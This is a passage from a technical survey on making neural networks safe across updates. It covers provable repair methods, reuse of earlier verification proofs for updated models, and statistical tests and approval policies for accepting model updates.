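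APRNN forces the network to be linear on each listed region, so a repair that holds at a region's corners holds throughout it. Tao and colleagues divided all the inputs covered by five safety rules into 27,600 small regions and repaired the aircraft network on every one of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies the five rules everywhere they apply. However, it has only 13,350 parameters, and the number of corners doubles with each input that can vary. Protecting a digit image against changes to 16 pixels involved 65,536 corners and took 3 hours 40 minutes, so protecting all 784 pixels this way is infeasible.

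*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids handling each corner separately by using interval limits in which the weights are unknowns. If an input lies between l and u, the lower limit v of its product with a weight w must satisfy v ≤ lw and v ≤ uw. An alarm with 784 inputs would need 1,568 such constraints, whereas the corner method would have to handle 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. In later layers the limits depend on the repair, so the tool, PREPARED, changes only the biases in those layers to keep the problem linear.

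PREPARED repaired all 423 networks in a set of problems from a 2022 verification competition, taking at most 45 seconds for each. Each network violated one requirement. When a network had to satisfy all its requirements together, PREPARED succeeded on 62 of 66 problems. Its limits can be loose, so it may fail to find a repair that exists. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) combines similar limits with last-layer repair. It bounds the features over all inputs that count as similar to a given one, then finds the smallest change to the last layer that makes the network treat those inputs alike.

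### Keeping the effect local

Even the smallest change that corrects a failure can make a network much less accurate on other inputs. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, examined digit classifiers that an earlier method had repaired with minimal changes to the output layer. Correcting one image reduced accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, and correcting 25 reduced it to 6.7%, which is worse than guessing.

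Their own method, REASSURE, leaves the original network alone and adds a patch h(x) to its output. Let p(x) be the linear correction needed on the faulty piece, and K an upper limit on its size. A small support network g(x) equals 1 on that piece and falls quickly to 0 outside it. The patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K · g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K · g(x) − K).

In one of the paper's examples, the output must be at most 2 but is 2.6 at a certain input, where p = −0.9 and K = 1. With g = 1, the formula gives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which lowers the output to 1.7. Where g = 0, both terms are 0 and the output doesn't change.

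Fu and Li prove that the patch does not affect pieces that do not touch the repaired one. They also prove that, if g falls steeply enough, the patch does not make a correct neighbouring piece incorrect. On a simplified aircraft network with about 3,000 parameters, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty pieces in 2.5 seconds and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, compared with 85.6% for PRDNN. On a modified AlexNet with 60 million parameters, correcting the output for 50 photographs reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3% with REASSURE and to 68.9% with PRDNN. The REASSURE patch to AlexNet started from a late layer, so its effect was local in the space of that layer's features but not in the space of images.

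A local repair leaves similar failures elsewhere unfixed. When Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair a network on 100 foggy digits, its accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits did not improve. APRNN improved that accuracy by 19 to 32 percentage points, depending on the network, but reduced accuracy on clear digits by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Adding patches also makes a network larger and slower. After 500 patches, a network that started with 150,210 parameters had 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

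Tao and colleagues also dispute the claim that REASSURE is sound and complete. They show that it can return a wrong repair when two points in the same piece have conflicting requirements, or when neighbouring pieces have different requirements. The aircraft experiment is unaffected because one requirement covered all the pieces, but the counterexamples are a good reason to verify a patched network again.

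| Method | Named failures removed | Smallest change | Effect confined | Architecture kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Only if a later check confirms it | No | No | Yes |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur (PRDNN) | Points, and regions of one or two dimensions | Yes, in one layer's weights | No | No |
| Fu and Li (REASSURE) | Points and linear pieces, if their requirements do not conflict | Yes, in the output, among repairs linear on the piece | Yes | No |
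| Tao and colleagues (APRNN) | Points, and regions with few corners | Only among repairs that meet its extra constraints | No | Yes |
| Tao and Thakur (PREPARED) | Regions, including boxes with many dimensions | Only among repairs that its limits can prove | No | Yes |

### Larger models

On larger models, most published repairs cover lists of individual inputs. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024) repair the last layer of image classifiers, changing only the weights for classes on the list. The scores of all other classes stay fixed, so the correct class only has to beat the highest of those scores and the new scores of the other classes on the list. If the images come from 20 of 1,000 classes, this reduces the number of unknowns to a fiftieth. For 700 images, it cut the repair time from almost eight hours to under five minutes.

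The table shows results for this tool, PRoViT, and for the earlier ones. Every repaired model classified all the images on its list correctly.

| Tool and network | Parameters | Images on the list | Accuracy lost on ordinary images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, SqueezeNet | 0.7 million | 752 | 5.3 points | 8 min |
| APRNN, ResNet-152 | 60 million | 50 | 1.3 points | 49 min |
| APRNN, VGG19 | 144 million | 50 | 0.7 points | 61 min |
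| PRoViT, ViT-L/32 (a vision transformer) | about 300 million | 10,000 | 0.02 points | 52 min |
| PRoViT, ResNet-152 | 60 million | 2,000 | 11.3 points | 31 min |

The 10,000 images are rotated and weather-corrupted versions of only 100 photographs, so they vary less than 10,000 separate photographs would. Even so, accuracy on corrupted versions of other photographs from the same classes rose by 32 points. Nawas and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why last-layer repair harms ResNet-152 so much more than a vision transformer.

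Repairing inner layers of a transformer is harder. Most transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. When APRNN repaired 100 images on a small digit classifier with GELU, accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 42 points. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired the second-to-last layer of BERT and DistilBERT, two language models used here to classify texts. The method approximates the effect of a weight change by a straight line, solves for a small change, and repeats from the new weights. Because of the approximation, the guarantee depends on checking the finished network.

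The repaired models passed that check, correctly classifying all 47 to 108 listed attacks and all 200 to 800 ordinary texts that the constraints protected. But they misclassified 7% to 16% of other ordinary texts, which the constraints did not cover and the models had all classified correctly before the repair. When the constraints protected no ordinary texts, accuracy fell almost to zero.

Hsu and colleagues also certify a radius around each repaired input within which the answer cannot change. This radius is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, divided by twice a limit on how fast that lead can change. It measures distance between internal features, and replacing one word can move these a long way, so it does not give the number of words an attacker could change without changing the answer.

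The nearest result for current large language models is *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), which enforces constraints on the gradients of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Gradients measure how strongly a model's output responds to each part of its input, so constraining them does not prove that any answer is right.

### The attacker's next move

The main objection to provable repair is that it covers only the listed failures, while an attacker looks for others. After the smallest repair, the alarm sounds only when x₂ is at most 2x₁, so an attacker can silence it again by raising x₂ from 2 to 2.01. The language models have the same weakness. After WARP had corrected every listed attack, new texts produced by the same six attack methods still fooled the models 31% to 56% of the time. Repairs without proofs also have this problem. *DeepProv* (2025), which changes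 selected parts of a network by heuristic rules, reports that repairs for one attack give only partial protection against others.

Region repair narrows the gap. The alarm repaired for x₂ between 1.8 and 2.2 stays correct under any change within that range. If the range covers every change an attacker can make to this input, no attack on it can succeed. The maker still has to think of the other inputs that need such a region.

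Engineers can extend a repair to a larger set by keeping a growing list of constraints. A verifier searches the set for a violation, the engineers add a constraint to rule it out, and the solver repairs the model again. They must keep all the earlier constraints, or a new repair may undo an old one. If the verifier eventually proves that no violation remains, the whole set is safe, but the loop may not finish in a reasonable time. Tao and Thakur built two such loops from earlier editing methods, and within ten minutes per problem these solved only 117 and 185 of the 423 problems that PREPARED solved. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) combines repair and verification for controllers.

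Inputs outside the verified set still need testing, because a repair can cause robustness negative flips there or move the weights outside a safe region computed earlier.

### When repair is impossible

When APRNN or PREPARED finds no repair, another method may still find one. The general problem is to change at most k weights so that every input in a region gets a permitted output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that this problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ if the new weights must come from a finite list, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Researchers generally believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP does. Practical tools therefore solve restricted versions of the repair problem.

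PRDNN is more conclusive, because contradictory constraints prove that no change to the chosen layer of its second copy will work. For the 752 images on SqueezeNet, it found repairs in seven of ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on one. On the aircraft network, only the last layer could be repaired.

Changing only the later layers cannot repair some failures. If a dangerous input and a harmless one produce the same features, the later layers give both the same output, so the engineers have to retrain the earlier layers or enlarge the network. If the inputs themselves are identical, as when a camera in fog records the same image for an empty road and an obstacle, retraining cannot help either, and the system needs another sensor.

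Retraining is also the better choice when a repair exists but worsens the model too much on other inputs, or when nobody can describe the failure as a set of inputs, as with a car that misses pedestrians at dusk. Until the repaired or retrained model is ready, the maker has to withdraw the current one or keep it out of the conditions in which it fails.

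## Re-verifying the updated model by reusing the earlier proof

An updated model that lies outside any safe region computed in advance needs its own proof. Its maker can verify it from scratch, but this may take days and often repeats much of the proof for the old version. Researchers have therefore studied which parts of the old proof a verifier can reuse.

### What full verification involves

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. For ReLU networks, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure as a loop:

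1. Compute a lower limit on the quantity that the requirement restricts, such as the right class's lead over another class.
2. If the limit is high enough, this case is proved.
3. If it is too low, take the input that appears to cause the violation and run the network on it. If the violation is real, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Split the case in two, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, and return to step 1 for each.

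Splitting helps because a ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so its limits are no longer loose after the split. Once the verifier has split every ReLU, the limits are exact and the loop must end. But n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance network from earlier sections has 300 ReLUs, which could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases.

Most branches close long before that. Ugare and colleagues verified copies of the aircraft network with rounded weights, and the search needed 285 cases on average. They split the ranges of the network's five inputs instead of splitting the ReLUs, which works well for so few inputs but not for images with thousands of pixels.

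An annual competition measures what current verifiers can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 requirements and refuting 1,182. Average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes per problem, depending on the type of network. The runner-up, which settled 3,108, was a new program that two researchers had produced in two months with an AI coding agent.

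| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
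| Residual networks for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone does not predict difficulty well, since the image generators are much larger than the classifiers but have only five varying inputs. The last row understates the success rate on ordinary photographs, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, removed the problems that a simple method could prove. The benchmark for vision transformers used networks with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, so verifying whole language models is still far from feasible.

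Much of this success comes from splitting. On the aircraft networks, a deliberately simple program that computes limits without splitting proved 54 of the 139 requirements that hold, while the three best programs proved all 139.

Verification also takes a lot of computing time for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, each to be checked on 10,000 test images. Of these 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. Those alone took about 35 days of computing time, and a maker who verifies from scratch has to repeat the work after every update.

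### When the set of inputs grows

Cheng and Yan distinguish proving that an unchanged network is safe on a larger set of inputs from proving that a network is safe after its parameters have changed, possibly on a larger set of inputs as well. They assume that engineers have kept at least one of three things from the old proof: bounds on the values in each layer, a Lipschitz constant, or a simplified network that stands in for the real one.

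The old proof shows that any values within one layer's limits lead to values within the next layer's limits, and that the last layer's limits lie inside the safe set. So if the added inputs lead to values within the old limits at the second layer, the old proof also shows that their outputs are in the safe set.

Cheng and Yan illustrate this with a network that begins

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂), n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

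n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

When both inputs lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic shows that n₁ and n₂ are at most 3 and n₃ is at least 0, so n₄ is at most 12. The engineers store this upper limit. Later they have to allow inputs up to 1.1, which raises the upper limits on n₁ and n₂ to 3.1 and the one on n₄ to 12.4, above the stored limit.

But n₁ is large only when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and n₂ only when the reverse is true. An exact solver takes this into account and finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2, which it reaches at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. Since 6.2 is below 12, the old proof still applies. The solver had to examine only two layers, however many follow. If the values at the second layer had fallen outside the old limits, the engineers could have computed new limits for later layers until the new limits at some layer fell inside the old ones.

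Old limits can even cover inputs quite different from those in the first proof. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, studied a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. One set of inputs allowed every pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. The other allowed any change within a patch of two by two pixels. Neither set contains the other, but the limits for the patch fell inside those for the small changes in 61% of cases after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the share rises because limits become looser with depth and later layers treat similar images more alike. A verifier can stop as soon as the new limits fall inside the old ones.

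A Lipschitz constant L gives a quicker check, because the output can change by at most L times the change in the input. In Cheng and Yan's example, L is 100 and every added input lies within 0.02 of an old one, so the output can change by at most 2. The old proof showed that outputs lie in [1, 8], so outputs for the added inputs must lie in [−1, 10], which is still inside the safe range of [−10, 10]. At a distance of 0.03, the range would grow to [−2, 11] and the check would fail, even if every real output were safe. The check can easily fail this way in deep networks, where L tends to be very large.

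### When the parameters change

If an update changes the weights, the verifier has to check each step of the proof again, but it can check the steps separately. Suppose the two-weight network from the first section must give an output of at most 7 for every x in [0, 3]. With the old weights, 1 and 2, the first layer's values reach 3. The engineers store a slightly wider limit of 3.3, and the old proof still holds because 2 × 3.3 = 6.6, which is below 7.

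After an update, the weights are 1.05 and 2.1. The verifier makes two checks:

- The first layer's values reach 1.05 × 3 = 3.15, which is within 3.3.
- Any value up to 3.3 gives an output of at most 2.1 × 3.3 = 6.93, which is within 7.

Neither check depends on the other's result, so two computers can run them at the same time. In a deep network, each check involves only one layer, and layers that the update didn't change need no new check.

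A stored limit can be too tight or too loose. A limit of 3 would have failed the first check, and a limit of 3.6 would have failed the second, since 2.1 × 3.6 = 7.56. Engineers who expect updates should therefore leave some slack in the first proof and spread it over the layers. They can also keep the limits for only some layers. For example, keeping those after layers 2 and 4 of a six-layer network leaves three checks of two layers each, which take longer than single-layer checks but lose less precision.

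The third reusable part is a simplified network whose outputs include all those of the original. If every output of the simplified network is safe, so is every output of the original. After an update, the engineers only have to show that the simplified network's outputs also include all those of the updated network.

Cheng and Yan tested the layer limits on their one-tenth-scale car. They drove it around a track, recorded when the network's internal values left the verified range, and fine-tuned the network four times. Re-proving the requirement for the wider range took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original proof time. Re-proving it after the parameters changed took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slower of two checks that ran in parallel. The highest figure came from a network whose original proof had been quick, so there was less time to save.

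These savings apply only to the layers after the convolutions, because the verifiers available at the time could not handle the car's whole network. The proofs therefore covered ranges of internal values, not sets of camera images, so a monitor has to check that each new image produces values inside those ranges. The fine-tuning also left the convolutions unchanged. The requirement held after every update, so the test did not measure how much extra work a failed attempt at reuse adds.

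### Reusing the case splits

Ugare and colleagues reuse the tree of case splits from the earlier branch-and-bound proof. Every input turns each ReLU either on or off, so the final cases in the tree cover all possibilities for any network with the same architecture, whatever its weights. The bounds for each case depend on the weights, so the verifier must recompute them. If a case no longer passes, the verifier splits it further, so the method remains sound and complete.

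In one small example used to illustrate IVAN, the verifier computed bounds for nine cases in the old proof and had to split four of them. The proof for the new network starts from the five cases that were not split, so it needs only five bound calculations. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time, which reduces the number to three. If it has to make new splits, it favours the ones that were most useful in the old proof.

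The main experiments tested IVAN on networks compressed by rounding their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The table shows IVAN's speedup over verifying from scratch, measured by total time on all the problems that verifying from scratch solved.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
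| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.2 | 1.25 |

Most of the gain came from hard problems. The time for one proof fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28, while many easy proofs became slightly slower. The advantage disappears as the update grows. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch on all five image networks. With changes of up to 10%, it was slower on four of them because the old splits no longer suited the new network. They did not test fine-tuned networks, whose weights may change a lot in some layers and hardly at all in others.

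If only the last layer changes, a short calculation can replace the new run. Let m be the smallest lead of the right class over a rival that the old proof guarantees, and R the greatest possible length of the list of features entering the last layer, treated as a vector. Let ‖E‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The update can then reduce the lead by at most √2 · ‖E‖ · R, so the requirement still holds if

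‖E‖ ≤ m / (√2 · R).

With m = 0.5 and R = 10, ‖E‖ can be up to 0.035. If the change is spread evenly over 1,000 weights, each weight can change by about 0.001, which is enough for fine rounding but not for much new learning.

### Which facts survive an update

Some facts from an old proof become false when the weights change, and a verifier that reuses them is no longer sound. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) study one kind of these facts, called conflicts, in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. A conflict is a combination of ReLU settings that no input violating the requirement can produce. Once a verifier has recorded a conflict, it can skip every later case that contains it.

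Suppose a network contains ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(0.5 − x). They cannot both be on, because x would have to be above 1 and below 0.5. If an update changes the 0.5 to 1.5, every x between 1 and 1.5 turns both on. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip those inputs and could declare a requirement met when it is not.

Elsaleh and colleagues therefore reuse conflicts only when the network is the same and the new question is stricter, such as one that covers fewer inputs. This still helps after an update, because a maker usually has many related questions about the new version. In one test, the researchers looked for the largest change to a digit image that leaves its classification intact, which takes a series of checks with different limits on the change. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. In a second test, the verifier checked 491 requirements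 for a spacecraft docking controller by repeatedly dividing the set of inputs, and the average fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up.

| Part of the old proof | More inputs, same weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer limits | Valid from the layer where the new values fit inside them | Check each changed layer again |
| Lipschitz constant | Valid if it also holds on the added inputs | Compute it again |
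| Simplified network | Check its coverage and its safety on the added inputs | Check that it covers the new version; its own safety proof stands |
| ReLU case splits | Still cover every case; compute the limits again | Still cover every case; compute the limits again |
| Learned conflicts | Not valid | Not valid |

### Bounding the difference between two versions

Differential verification computes limits on how much the old and new models' outputs can differ. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in 2020 with a program called ReluDiff. The method can prove a requirement about that difference, such as the earlier one for the insulin pump.

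Bounding each version's output separately and then subtracting gives a loose bound on their difference. In the example above, the old outputs lie in [0, 6] and the new ones in [0, 6.615]. Subtracting these intervals gives a difference anywhere in [−6, 6.615], as if one version could receive x = 0 while the other received x = 3.

The direct method carries the difference through the layers. If d is the difference between the two versions' values after one layer and z is the old version's value there, the difference before the next ReLU is

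W′d + (W′ − W)z + (b′ − b),

where W′ and b′ are the new weights and biases. The first term passes on the earlier difference, and the others add what the update changed in this layer. A ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge it or reverse its sign. In the example, the first layer's values differ by 0.05x, which lies in [0, 0.15]. The outputs then differ by

2.1 × [0, 0.15] + 0.1 × [0, 3] = [0, 0.615].

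This range is exact, and about a twentieth as wide as the one from subtraction. Since the old outputs were at most 6, the new outputs are at most 6.615, so the limit of 7 still holds.

Applied to every class score, a limit like this also supplies the δ that the earlier certificate against negative flips requires.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) presents a newer program, VeryDiff, which replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that represent how several quantities depend on the same inputs. On digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved difference requirements for larger sets of inputs when it tracked the difference between the two networks directly than when it analysed them separately.

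The direct method slowed a different check, which tests whether both versions always rank the same class first. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that this limitation is inherent to the approach. If the old version scores two classes at 5.01 and 5.00, even a tiny difference between the versions can reverse their order, so knowing that the difference is small does little to show that the ranking is unchanged. On two families of networks, the method became useful again when the requirement covered only inputs on which a version was sufficiently confident. This requirement is often more sensible for a maker, because a changed answer matters less where the old version scored the top classes almost equally.

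### When the physical world changes

Safety proofs for a robot or a car also rely on equations for how it moves, and those equations may need updating while the controller stays the same. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) call a change to such equations a "verification-preserving model update" if it comes with a matching change to the safety proof.

A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where b is its braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, that is 25 metres on a dry road with b = 8 and 50 metres on a wet one with b = 4. If the engineers prove their braking rule for every positive b, they only need to insert a new number when the road changes from dry to wet. Adding a slope changes the equations, so part of the proof needs new steps.

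When the correct equations are unknown, Fulton and Platzer's method starts with several candidate models and permits only actions that are safe under all of them. While both road models remain possible, the car must leave 50 metres. If it then measures a deceleration of 8 m/s² under full braking, it can discard the wet-road model and use the shorter distance. The controller can also choose safe actions that help distinguish the models.

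The proof limits which actions a neural network can take but doesn't depend on its weights, so its maker can retrain it without redoing the proof. This avoids the size limits of neural network verifiers, but it requires equations that describe the danger. The guarantee fails if none of the candidate models is accurate, as on an icy road with b = 2, or if a discarded model later becomes accurate, for example because it starts to rain. The car's measurements of speed and distance must also be correct.

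### When reuse fails

A new model can be safe even if the attempt to reuse the proof fails. Suppose the update had changed the two weights to 1.2 and 1.5. The first layer's values would then reach 3.6, above the stored limit of 3.3, even though the output would never exceed 5.4.

The next step that takes the least computation is to search for a real violation with an attack program, because finding one would show that the property can't be proved. If the search finds nothing, Cheng and Yan suggest replacing the limit that failed and carrying the new one forward until it fits inside an old limit again. Here, the new limit of 3.6 gives an output of at most 1.5 × 3.6 = 5.4, which completes the proof. If the new limits never fit, a verifier can check whether the network can produce the additional values. At worst, the problem begins in the first layer and the engineers have to verify the whole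 network again. For large updates, they might start a fresh run while trying to reuse the old proof and take whichever finishes first, since old case splits can slow a verifier down.

If a full run finds a violation, it gives the engineers a failing input they can use to repair the model before verifying it again. A run that ends without an answer is harder to deal with. The maker can give the verifier more time, or prove the requirement for a smaller set of inputs and have a monitor reject the rest. The maker can also retrain the network so that its limits are tighter, but this can reduce accuracy. One of the competition's networks, trained this way on small photographs, classified 83.5% of them correctly and was proved robust on 66%, even though the proof covered only changes of at most 2/255 per colour value.

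If none of this works, the maker can keep using the old version, provided it is still safe on the inputs it now receives. Testing the new version instead would guarantee only its average behavior.

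## Accepting updates on test data, once and in sequence

Some models are too large to verify, and some requirements are too vague to write down as a set of inputs. The maker then has to judge an update by its results on test cases, and these can give only a statistical guarantee about average behaviour. Statisticians know how to run one test well, but a model that changes every month needs many, and the chance of at least one error grows with each test.

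### One acceptance test

Consider a model that looks for tumours in scans. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with a tumour whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without one whom it clears. No finite test can tell "equally good" from "very slightly worse", so the maker sets a non-inferiority margin ε for each measure, the largest loss that is still acceptable. If D is the new version's true performance minus the old version's, the test decides between

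H₀: D ≤ −ε (the loss is unacceptable) and H₁: D > −ε.

The update passes only if the data contradict H₀. For an estimate D̂ with a normal distribution and standard error σ, a test at the 5% level requires

D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε.

With a plus sign instead of a minus before 1.645σ, the rule blocks an update only when a test detects significant harm. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, this version released a harmful update in 99.7% of trials. Collecting less data increases σ, which makes this version easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder.

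An update must pass tests of both sensitivity and specificity, and each test can use the full 5% significance level. An update with an unacceptable loss in sensitivity, for example, can be released only if it passes the sensitivity test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing several candidates raises the risk, because each one is another chance for a bad update to pass. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed at the 5% level, at least one was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

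The number of cases needed depends on γ, the distance between the update's true performance and the limit −ε. For right-or-wrong scores, a test based on Hoeffding's bound accepts a good update with probability at least 1 − β if each measure has

n ≥ (2/γ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

cases, where α is the level of the test and K is the number of measures. Suppose the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the margin is 2 points, α is 5% and β is 10%. The formula then asks for about 60,000 patients with a tumour and as many without.

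That figure is pessimistic because it ignores how often the two versions agree. If they disagree on 4% of patients, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,100 patients in each group, though an approximation does not strictly guarantee the 5%. Even 1,100 can be hard to find. If one person in a hundred has a tumour, finding 1,100 patients with tumours means scanning about 110,000 people.

To check the overall error rate, experts only have to label the cases on which the two versions disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* shows that the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to (ρ/ε)², where ρ is the share of such cases, so halving ρ cuts the labelling to about a quarter. If ρ is below ε, no labels are needed, because the update cannot raise the error rate by more than ρ.

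A pass means that the update got through a test that stops at least 95% of unacceptable updates, not that the update is 95% likely to be acceptable. Suppose a maker proposes 100 updates, of which 90 are unacceptable and 10 are acceptable, and the test accepts 80% of the acceptable ones. It will accept about 4.5 unacceptable updates and 8 acceptable ones, so about 36% of the accepted updates are unacceptable.

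Many makers use a weaker rule and accept any gain on validation data. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) checked updates accepted this way on separate data in five collections of prediction tasks. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of them brought no improvement. That share was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less and at most 4% for gains above two points. BRIDGE chooses an update on two thirds of the data, judges it on the remaining third, rotates the thirds, and accepts the update only if a lower limit on the gain exceeds a margin. This method reduced the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement to 1.7% or less in every collection. On 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero, but the tasks came from only six sources, too few to be confident about results on new sources. These shares describe the rule's record over many tasks and cannot be used to certify any single update.

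### Testing under attack

The same kind of test can cover attacks. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a model (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test of whether its error rate under a given attack, averaged over the population, is below α. The test must have a probability below ζ of wrongly declaring a model safe. With α = 10%, ζ = 5% and 1,000 fresh images, a test based on Hoeffding's bound would require an observed error rate under attack of at most 6.1%. Running attacks takes a lot of computation, which PROSAC reduces by using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for quantities that are slow to evaluate.

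The team applied it to vision transformers and residual networks under four attack programs. Transformers were generally more robust than residual networks, and large models more robust than small ones. These models are far beyond what a complete verifier can handle, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the attack used in the test, not a better one. A model that passes at 10% may still fail on one input in ten, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

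### Why passing every test is not enough

If a maker releases twenty updates and each is allowed to score up to half a point below its predecessor, all twenty can stay within that limit and the model can still end up ten points worse. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

The second problem is that harmful updates can pass by chance. If twenty harmful updates are each tested independently at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Requiring every update to be strictly better than the last would stop the first kind of decline, but not this problem.

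Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied both problems together. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting companies change medical software under a protocol approved in advance (see "Approving, releasing and withdrawing an update"), but had not specified the statistics. Feng and colleagues treat the protocol as online hypothesis testing, in which proposals arrive one by one and each decision must be made without knowing what comes later. The company may propose any update, including bad ones, and may learn from earlier results.

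They represent what counts as acceptable by a graph. Each version is a point, and an arrow runs from f to f′ if f′ is within the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Take a margin of 5 points and three versions:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 |
| B | 77.5 | 81.25 |
| C | 78.75 | 78.75 |

There is an arrow from A to B because sensitivity falls by less than 5 points and specificity rises. There is an arrow from B to C because specificity falls by less than 5 points and sensitivity rises. There is no arrow from A to C because C is worse on both measures. A policy that compares each proposal only with the latest version can therefore allow the model to move from A to C in two acceptable steps, and further pairs of updates can keep making it worse indefinitely.

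Comparing each update with the first version instead prevents the model from gradually becoming worse than when it started, but it allows all later improvements to be lost. If the model has improved from 70% to 90%, an update that lowers it to 75% still passes.

### Spending an error budget

Feng, Emerson and Simon call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Their first policy limits the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. It works as follows:

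1. When the maker proposes a version, the policy assigns it a test level αₜ. The levels in the current window may add up to at most α.
2. It compares the proposal with the approved versions from oldest to newest, each time at the full level αₜ, and stops at the first failure.
3. It repeats the comparison as new patients arrive, up to a fixed waiting time, with thresholds that allow for the repeated looks.
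4. When a test leaves the window, its level returns to the budget.

With α = 0.2 and 15 proposals in the window, an equal split gives each about 1.3%. An infinite window would give the strongest guarantee, but the budget would run down until hardly any update could pass. A finite window avoids this, but an average of 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 steps still allows two or three in 200 steps.

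The second policy controls bad approval and benchmark ratios, and allows more errors when the model is really improving. A benchmark is an approved version that has also been shown to beat the previous benchmark, with no margin for loss. The policy keeps

expected bad approvals ≤ α · (1 + expected new benchmarks),

and applies a similar limit to versions wrongly named as benchmarks. Each new benchmark thus adds another α to the budget. Counting approvals instead of benchmarks would be easy to abuse, because a maker could switch back and forth between two versions that are acceptable to each other and earn budget every time.

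In the simulations, both policies used α = 0.2, a window of 15 steps and margins of 5 points. The table shows the sensitivity of the final version in per cent, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and recover | Retraining on growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
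| Approve everything | Useless classifier | 71.1 | 95.8 | 80.3 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 95.6 | 80.2 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 80.3 |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8 | 79.9 | 95.2 | 80.1 |
| Limit the ratios | 77.7 | 79.9 | 95.4 | 80.2 |

In the first scenario, the policy that compares each update with the latest version approved about nine updates and lost more than 7 points. In the second, the policy that compares each update with the first version lost much of the earlier progress. Only the two policies with an error budget did well in all four scenarios.

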